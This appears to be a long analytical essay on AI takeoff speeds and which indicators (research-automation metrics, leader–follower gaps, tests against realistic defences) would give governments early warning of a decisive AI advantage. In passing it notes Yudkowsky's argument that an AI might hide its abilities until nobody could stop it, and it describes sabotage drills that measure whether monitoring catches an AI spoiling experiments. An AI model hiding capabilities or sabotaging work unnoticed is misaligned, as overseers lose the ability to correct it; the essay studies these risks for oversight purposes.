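The fear of missing the warning is probably exaggerated for AI that transforms the whole economy, because growth would speed up noticeably before the most extreme changes. The fear is more reasonable if one company accelerates its own research or one state gains a narrow military capability, since few outsiders would see either.

People who expect ample warning argue that weaker systems will come before stronger ones, that past technologies mostly improved smoothly, that organisations adopt AI slowly, and that with so many people watching, someone will notice the signs.

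### Weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano made the best-known version of this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Anyone who can build a powerful machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and it would still have been very useful. AI that takes several years to transform the world should therefore come before AI that can do it in one year. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarises the argument and the debate that followed.

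Christiano predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 25 years. If he is right, growth would average about 19% a year for four years before it reached 100%. Governments could use those years to test AI slightly below human level and prepare for what came next. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

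A four-year doubling may not give four years' warning, though. Suppose AI produces 1.5 units of output a year and the rest of the economy produces 100. If AI's output triples every year and the rest grows by 3%, total output more than doubles over the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, which is the pattern Christiano predicted. Annual growth over those five years would be 6%, 11%, 25%, 56% and 105%. Observers might dismiss the 6% as an ordinary boom and become alarmed only at the 11%, a little under two years before the one-year doubling began. A government that needed 18 months to prepare would barely have enough time, and Kokotajlo's argument that a decisive event could come before faster growth would still apply.

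### Yudkowsky's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden takeoff, debated Christiano in late 2021. He doubted that the weaker systems would show up in economic output. He argued that regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after AI could drive them, whereas a dangerous AI would act without regulatory approval. An AI might also hide its abilities until nobody could stop it.

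Christiano has mostly been right so far that companies would deploy weaker systems, since AI developers have sold a long series of them. But Anthropic kept its stronger Model 2 for internal use, so sales are a less reliable guide to the newest systems.

Yudkowsky also denied that progress has to be smooth. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to science and nuclear weapons. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so large and easy improvements went unused. He argued that AI companies want their products to be useful and will find such improvements early. Alexander thought this was a good reason not to put much weight on the comparison with evolution.

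Christiano accepts, however, that features nobody is trying to improve can change very quickly. If developers are mainly improving AI at programming and office work, an ability such as tracking submarines could improve suddenly as a side effect, without a series of weaker products appearing first as a warning.

They also disagreed about AI that improves itself. Christiano had written that AI mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap might be only a month, or even an hour. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and grows if each produces 1.001. The gradual rise in AI's share of research work fits Christiano's description but does not show how long the mediocre stage will last.

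For an observer, the most important disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano was about what to measure. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows where on the smooth curves of AI progress the dangerous abilities lie. A forecaster might correctly predict a model's score in 2027 without knowing whether a model with that score could invent a superweapon. Christiano replied that he could make gradual predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark, and challenged Yudkowsky to propose a better measure. That challenge does not resolve Yudkowsky's point, which is a serious problem for every indicator based on a trend.

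### How often has technology jumped?

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measures each by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

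Of the 38 trends the group studied, 20 had a jump of at least ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the group deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Ten events caused all the large, robust ones. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses what may have produced each:

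| Event | Measure | Size of jump | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 years | Start of a century of rapid pyramid building |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years | Cable replaced ships |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | Ship size | About 400 years | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 years | The first cable had failed after about a month |
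| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 years | Germany wanted a psychological weapon |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 years | Aircraft could at last fly far enough |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 years | Perhaps a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 years | New physics, huge spending and a critical mass |
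| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 years | A missile must fly very fast to go that far |
| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 years | A new class of materials |

Most of these jumps gave nobody power over rivals. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception. The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years' progress, although Grace notes that two trends are too few to settle much.

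Some jumps were also predictable. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and a ballistic missile has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean. Anyone tracking rocket speeds in the early 1950s could have worked out that the speed record would leap once missiles had that range. This supports the view that trends give warning, but the forecast required knowing how far a missile had to travel, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI.

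The survey's findings are less reassuring about side effects. Trends in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This fits Christiano's point that a feature can change abruptly when nobody is mainly trying to improve it.

Jumps also tended to come with faster progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, outsiders who saw the jump in public models at Claude Mythos Preview should have suspected a lasting acceleration sooner than most did.

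The survey's threshold for a jump is also too high for this subject. It excludes jumps of less than ten years, so a sudden gain worth three years of AI progress would count as smooth, even though a gain that size can matter if a lead of months can.

### Smooth progress can still be fast

Even smooth progress gives less warning if it speeds up. Suppose an observer knows that a dangerous ability will appear 30 points above today's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 15 points a year, roughly Anthropic's old pace, the observer has two years of warning. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, the warning shrinks to about 12 months, too short for a government that needs 18.

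Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy reached a similar conclusion with a model in which AI improves continuously. His best guess was that AI would take less than a year to go from matching professionals at nearly all mental work to greatly surpassing them. The main reason was that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and the first AI to match them could increase the effort going into better software more than tenfold.

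### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even very capable AI changes little until organisations adopt it. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they distinguish capability, which is what a system can do in a test, from power, which is what people allow it to do in the world. An AI might know more than any medical researcher, but it could not do a researcher's job unless society let it run experiments on patients. On this view, no level of capability suddenly changes the balance of power, because people decide at each step how much authority to give AI.

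Adoption also produces visible signs. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan matches each stage to a way of measuring it. Benchmarks track new methods, and "uplift studies" test how much a product helps its users. Surveys then show early adoption, and economic indicators show when organisations have adapted. An observer who misses one of these signs should see the next.

This argument is strong for hospitals, banks and factories, where adoption involves many people and often outside regulators, but much weaker for a single organisation that controls its own tools and staff. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months of 2026. Outsiders know this only because the company published the figures. A defence ministry could adopt AI just as quickly without publishing anything, and no business survey would include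 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit, but they say they could be wrong and that the result might include some sudden effects even if most of the economy adopted AI slowly. They therefore want early warning systems for self-improving AI.

### Many watchers

A secret project would have to escape many kinds of observer. Rivals study every new model, investors read company accounts, millions of users try out new abilities, and security services spy on foreign laboratories. Each sees only part of what a project does, but a warning from just one of them might be enough.

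Suppose five watchers judge independently. Each has a 30% chance of raising the alarm if somebody is close to a decisive advantage, and a 10% chance if nobody is.

| When the government acts | Chance if the threat is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| When any watcher raises the alarm | 83% | 41% | 2 |
| When at least three do | 16% | 0.9% | 19 |

With many watchers, somebody will probably notice a real threat, but a single warning is weak evidence. Someone who initially put the probability of a threat at 20% would raise it only to about 34%. Agreement among three watchers would raise it to about 83%, but a government that waited for that would miss five out of six real threats. Real watchers are also less independent than these figures assume, because they often rely on the same leaks and company statements.

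Observers can disagree even when they have the same facts. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, while others who could try the same model saw only a marginal improvement. *AGI is not a milestone* suggests that people were thinking of different kinds of work, some much closer to automation than others. In 2026, METR and nostalgebraist similarly disagreed about why Anthropic's progress had doubled. Having more observers helps counter secrecy but does less to resolve disputes like these.

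### What did observers foresee in 2025 and 2026?

Developments since early 2025 offer a partial test of how well people anticipate AI progress. The most useful forecasts are in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates sharply.

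Both camps thought AI could match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on all the benchmarks that leading developers then reported, and perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3. This forecast has held up well. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, though only with OpenAI's own set-up.

Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he and Claude had found together of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem posed in 1859, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so the forecast has not clearly failed, but AI has come much closer to independent discovery than the forecast suggested.

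Christiano and Yudkowsky also bet on mathematics. Yudkowsky thought it somewhat more likely than Christiano did that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's wider view. Even if the result was twice as likely under his view as under Christiano's, someone who began 50% confident in his view should move only to 67%.

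The pace of progress has surprised people more than its direction. Cotra's forecast for the length of tasks AI could complete was out of date within weeks, and METR's staff did not expect the acceleration they found at Anthropic. By the time of the joint statement, the *AI 2027* forecasters' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can had slipped from 2028 to 2030, from 2031 to 2035 and from 2031 to 2033. In November 2026 their group shortened its forecasts sharply. If its latest view is right, the earlier revisions went in the wrong direction.

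Observers have also underestimated how quickly followers catch up. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 surprised many analysts. Kapoor and Narayanan think these analysts were surprised because they pictured AI as something like a nuclear weapon, which is hard to copy. DeepSeek's unexpected success favoured the general-purpose hypothesis, whereas the acceleration at one company slightly favoured the weapon-like one.

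### What would change each side's mind?

The joint statement came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people, and do nearly everything faster and cheaper. This directly supports the late-separation claim, because if both camps expect much the same events over the next few years, those events can provide little evidence about which camp is right.

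Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They expect a shortage of real-world data and experience to limit such self-improvement, while *AI 2027* predicts dramatic acceleration once AI fully automates AI research. The clearest test would therefore be whether progress speeds up dramatically after a company automates its research. If it barely sped up, that would be good evidence against the *AI 2027* forecast. But a company could run this test in secret, and if progress did accelerate dramatically, little warning time might remain.

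A safer test is whether AI can reliably handle ordinary chores, such as booking a flight on a normal website. According to Asterisk, *AI 2027* expects AI to overcome such failures plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. Anyone could check this, but neither side would be very surprised if AI still failed in late 2029, so the test may not distinguish the two views until the 2030s.

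Christiano predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This is easy to check, but if he is wrong, people might find out too late for the knowledge to help. A one-year doubling with no earlier four-year doubling would disprove the prediction, but by then the upheaval he expected people to see coming would already be under way.

Even if *AI 2027* proved clearly right about speed, that would not show that AI is weapon-like. If several countries automated AI research within weeks of one another, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about the pace of change but could still be right that nobody gains a lasting lead. Both sides agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and want governments to watch for it. In 2025 they were working together on metrics to tell their two predicted futures apart before either arrives.

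## Which indicators would warn earliest and most reliably?

The earliest useful warning would probably come from measures of how much AI research is automated, and the most reliable from tests of whether AI can defeat realistic defences. Outsiders can see little of either, because AI companies hold most of the data on research automation and governments would keep the test results secret.

### Measures of AI research automation

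In their RAND report on forecasting, Sarma and colleagues say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies can use new models in their own research before releasing them to customers, so this research may speed up before the public sees any change.

Six months before Alan Chan's paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics, which the table combines into nine rows:

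| Metric | What a change could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's results on research tasks, alone and compared with people (two metrics) | Whether AI could do the work | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast methods are improving | Larger training runs can also cause the gain |
| Staff surveys | Which work AI speeds up | People judge their own productivity poorly |
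| Researchers' time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Company priorities may have changed |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Fewer people doing the same work | Hiring may rise until AI can do the last human tasks |
| Compute by use | More AI doing research inside the company | More efficient models need less compute |
| Capital share of research spending | Computers replacing labour | Larger training runs and dearer chips also raise it |
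| AI's role in major decisions, and what it may do without approval (two metrics) | How much authority AI has | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Missed errors, sabotage attempts, sabotage drills and tests for misaligned behaviour (four metrics) | Whether people still control the research | Failures that nobody detects look like success |

A company would measure researchers' time with software that classifies what is on their screens. If researchers spent less time writing code and designing experiments and more time instructing AI and reviewing its work, that would be strong evidence of automation. But the software could not record how carefully they reviewed the work, or what they thought about away from their desks.

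The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on compute. If a company spends $8 billion of its $10 billion research budget on compute, its capital share is 80%. Adding a $10 billion training run raises the share to 90%, even if AI does no more of the research. Data on how the company uses its compute would distinguish this from automation, because automation should increase the compute used to run AI systems internally.

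The oversight measures matter for warning because a company's staff may be the first who could notice a decisive capability. One measure comes from sabotage drills, in which the company tells an AI to spoil an experiment and records how often its monitoring catches the attempt. If AI made more of the major decisions while reviewers caught fewer of its errors, even the staff might miss an important change.

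The apparent level of automation can depend greatly on the measure, and one measure can near its maximum when a stricter one has barely begun to rise. Chan and colleagues' September paper cites Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Yet in March 2026, AI did only 1% of the company's research and development work with just high-level human supervision.

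Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their March paper that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened. These metrics could also miss the most important step. If AI did everything except choose research directions, most of the metrics would already be high, and automating that last task might greatly speed up progress while barely changing them. Tests of judgment are therefore especially useful.

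Companies might also understate automation because they fear government intervention. The March paper suggests that outside organisations check the figures and that governments collect the most sensitive ones confidentially.

### Experiments with researchers

The obvious experiment is to compare how fast people work with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why this stopped working for METR. Its first trial, using data from early 2025, found that AI made experienced software developers about 20% slower. In the next trial, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the results probably left out the people who benefited most. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task.

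METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which is about four months newer. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same program, which fine-tuned (further trained) an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to make the program as fast as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

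That figure is the gain from switching models, not the total gain from using AI. It also counts only active human work, so it does not show whether the whole project finished sooner. METR describes the pilot note as unpolished and less reviewed than its main research. Still, anyone with access to new models could repeat the method and build a series of results. The task would eventually saturate, because a program can run only so fast.

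The pilot also does not show whether AI could replace a researcher, and the evidence on that is mixed. Chan and colleagues note in their September paper that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though it may take them hours or days. But they also cite a case in which AI systems working alone found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did.

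Surveys are cheaper but harder to interpret. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt gains that large and warned that estimates can differ widely because people choose different tasks once they have AI.

If AI made programming ten times as fast and changed nothing else, someone whose old work was 20% programming could do that work 1.2 times as fast. If they moved to projects that would once have been 80% programming, they could do those 3.6 times as fast as they would have without AI. The gain in value probably lies between the two, so a researcher could honestly report either a small speed-up or a large one.

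### How much faster must researchers be working?

Cotra's estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold allows for ideas getting harder to find, but most of it comes from two steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while compute still adds one, methods must contribute three, or three times as much as before. If methods had originally contributed twice as much as compute, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
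2. Better methods require researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the pace is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If AI speeds up only the labour, labour must increase by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times.

The result depends most on the second step. With an exponent of 0.5, the formula requires a 6-fold increase in labour for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast. If labour mattered more, with an exponent of 0.7, a 3.7-fold increase would be enough. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take a 21-fold increase.

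The formula also assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weight, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of improvement, which would not be enough for Cotra's first step. METR's result is therefore some evidence against such a tight bottleneck, if AI caused the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But if Anthropic's progress doubled mainly because it adopted reasoning models late, we can learn little from Cotra's calculation about how much AI helps researchers.

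The same arithmetic suggests that a change would show in researchers' work before it showed in benchmark scores. If compute and methods originally contributed equally, then for overall progress to speed up by 20%, methods would have to improve 1.4 times as fast and labour would have to double. That acceleration would be hard to detect from scores, since METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A doubling of researchers' speed should be easier to detect in a well-designed experiment.

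### Proposals for monitoring

Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want governments to track several imperfect indicators in real time, more like quantitative finance than traditional technology forecasting. They also want companies to measure research automation in standard formats, so that they could share the results if coordination became necessary. A company may hesitate to act alone for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulation, so they suggest industry agreements or a government-run exchange.

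One proposal is to decide in advance which events should make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Both triggers need tighter definitions. On 10 April 2026, the month the RAND report came out, METR published early results from a test called MirrorCode and announced in the title that AI could already do some weeks-long coding tasks. Whether that met the first trigger depends on how many such tasks are required and how well defined they may be. The second trigger had already been met by May if it refers to Anthropic's code. If it refers to work that AI did with only high-level supervision, it had not been met by August, when the share of such work had reached 26%.

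In their September paper, Chan and colleagues propose that companies report to governments and outside auditors what limits the pace of research, how much of the research AI does, and how people oversee it. Current laws require little of this. Governments could also require independent evaluators to test models before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside companies, as the US nuclear regulator places resident inspectors at power plants. To reduce the risk of conflict, countries could share information about incidents, agree on norms for reporting early warnings, and run war games.

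According to the September paper, nobody has a precise definition of when an intelligence explosion begins. A threshold of ten times today's pace would be clear, but a year of progress at today's pace would then take only about five weeks. A lower threshold would give more time to act but cause more false alarms.

### Why faster AI research may not be decisive

Rapid AI research does not by itself give anyone control over rivals. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. But they note that rivals might obtain the same technology and that new abilities might help defenders more than attackers.

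Physical technology may also lag behind AI. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks how much faster fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would advance once AI could do all their intellectual work. People who agree that such AI is close can still disagree greatly about this. If factories and physical experiments slow these fields, even superhuman AI might take years to produce a missile defence that could stop retaliation. A cyberweapon would face fewer of these limits.

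Suppose research has an 80% chance of accelerating sharply if AI is weapon-like and a 30% chance if it is general-purpose. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7, so observing a sharp acceleration would raise a 20% probability of weapon-like AI to 40%. A 40% probability might justify protecting power grids and sending in evaluators, but not bombing a data centre.

### Testing strategic effects directly

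A more direct approach is to test whether AI can do what a decisive advantage would require. A government could build a full copy of a power company's network and let an AI attack it while human and AI defenders respond as they would in a real attack. A navy could give an AI data from the navy's sensors and measure how often it found the navy's own submarines, since commanders could check its answers against their actual positions.

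Such tests would be much more informative than benchmarks because they include the defence. But success would show only that AI can defeat that defence. The advantage would be decisive only if rivals lacked similar AI and could not adapt in time. Failure could be falsely reassuring, because a rival might have a better model or use an attack that nobody had tested. Israel made a similar mistake in 1973 by watching Egyptian airfields.

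The public might hear nothing, whatever the test showed, because governments would have strong reasons to hide the results. Announcing a successful attack would reveal which defences fail, and announcing a successful submarine hunt would prompt rivals to change how they hide their submarines. A government that found its own deterrent vulnerable would not want to disclose that either.

Officials have more reason to disclose a danger when many organisations must act to prevent it. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a joint statement by the National Security Agency and two other US bodies on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz was still waiting for the situation to become clearer. A navy, by contrast,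 can respond to advances in submarine tracking by changing its tactics without telling the public.

### Comparing the indicators

The entries below are rough judgments. Each likelihood ratio applies when the indicator gives the alarming result described. Warning time is how long might pass between that result and a decisive advantage if AI is weapon-like.

| Indicator | Likelihood ratio | Warning time | Ease of manipulation | Who can see it |
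|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising benchmark scores | About 1.1 | Possibly years | Easy | Anyone |
| Faster growth in task horizons | About 1.5 | 6–18 months | Moderate | Anyone, for public models |
| Growth in total chips and data centres | About 1.1 | Years | Hard | Anyone |
| Sharp shift of compute to internal research | 3–4 | 6–24 months | Moderate | Developer, partly its cloud supplier |
| Faster GDP or productivity growth | About 1 | Little or none | Hard | Anyone |
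| Rising AI revenue or share prices | About 1 | Possibly years | Moderate | Anyone |
| Public warnings from staff | About 1.5 | Months to years | Easy | Anyone |
| Developer keeps a much stronger model for itself | About 2 | 6–18 months | Easy | Developer, invited evaluators |
| Sharp rise in AI research automation | 2–3 | 6–24 months | Moderate | Developer, invited evaluators |
| Leader-follower gap doubles, public models | About 3 | Up to 18 months | Easy | Anyone |
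| Leader-follower gap doubles, including unreleased models | 4–5 | 6–18 months | Hard if evaluators are independent | Evaluators with access to several developers |
| AI defeats realistic defences | 5–10 | Up to 2 years | Moderate | The government running the test |

The gap between public models is the best publicly visible indicator, but a leader could hide its lead by withholding its best model. Total chips and GDP are much harder to manipulate, but they would look similar whether AI was weapon-like or general-purpose. In RAND's ratings, Sarma and colleagues score compute trends as a highly robust signal of when advanced AI will arrive, but such trends can be robust without showing who will benefit.

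### Combining indicators that share a cause

Faster research inside one company could raise its benchmark scores, lengthen its task horizon and attract investors. An observer should not multiply the likelihood ratios of these signs as if they were independent. The correct method is to ask how much each new sign adds once the earlier ones are known:

P(A and B, in a given world) = P(A, in that world) × P(B, given A, in that world)

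Suppose evidence of research automation has already raised the probability of weapon-like AI from 20% to 40%, and the task horizon then starts growing faster. Considered alone, the faster growth might have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise the probability to 50%. But once research has accelerated, faster growth is likely with either kind of AI. If its probability is 95% with weapon-like AI and 90% with general-purpose AI, the ratio is only 1.06, and the probability of weapon-like AI rises to 41%.

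Evidence about whether rivals are keeping up adds more information. Suppose that, given the evidence so far, the gap with rivals, counting unreleased models, has a 45% chance of doubling if AI is weapon-like and a 15% chance if it is general-purpose. If the gap doubles, the probability that AI is weapon-like rises from 41% to about 68%.

Indicators with a common cause should usually move together, so it is informative when they do not:

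- If AI does much more of the research but progress does not speed up, experiments or a few human tasks may be holding it back. Removing that last obstacle could cause a sudden acceleration.
- If progress speeds up but AI does little more of the research, the cause may be a one-off change in method, or the company may be understating automation.
- If a company's internal measures rise while its public models stand still, it may be withholding its best work.
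- If test scores rise but models still fail at real work, as Hong found in Epoch's trial, the gains may be limited to tasks with checkable answers.
- If AI capability rises quickly but realistic defences hold, a decisive advantage is less likely for now.

An overall average would hide these differences, so a monitoring body should report each indicator separately, along with what it expected the other indicators to show.

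### Which small set would work best?

Three indicators would cover most of what an observer needs. Research automation at each leading developer would show whether progress is accelerating. The gap between developers, including their unreleased models, would show whether rivals are keeping up. Secret tests against realistic defences would show whether the leader could defeat those rivals. Data on how companies use their compute would be a useful cross-check, because they already track it closely to control costs.

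Tracking research automation requires at least one measure demanding enough that it will not saturate soon. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines AI research as fully automated if progress would slow by less than 25% after the leading company fired all its technical staff. No company will run that experiment, but one could give AI a few real projects without human help and compare the results with those of its staff. Unlike code counts and surveys, this comparison would measure what AI can do alone.

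Independent evaluators would need access to several companies at once and should report at least monthly. METR's assessment took 11 weeks at one company, and the task horizon would grow by more than 60% in that time at the recent pace. Evaluators could work faster if companies collected the data continuously and in the same format.

Even this set would miss some routes to a decisive advantage. A government could run its own project outside any reporting system, or steal a finished model and appear far behind until it used the model. Better sensors might expose submarines without any acceleration in AI research. All three indicators might also change within a few weeks of one another, leaving too little time to build defences that take 18 months.
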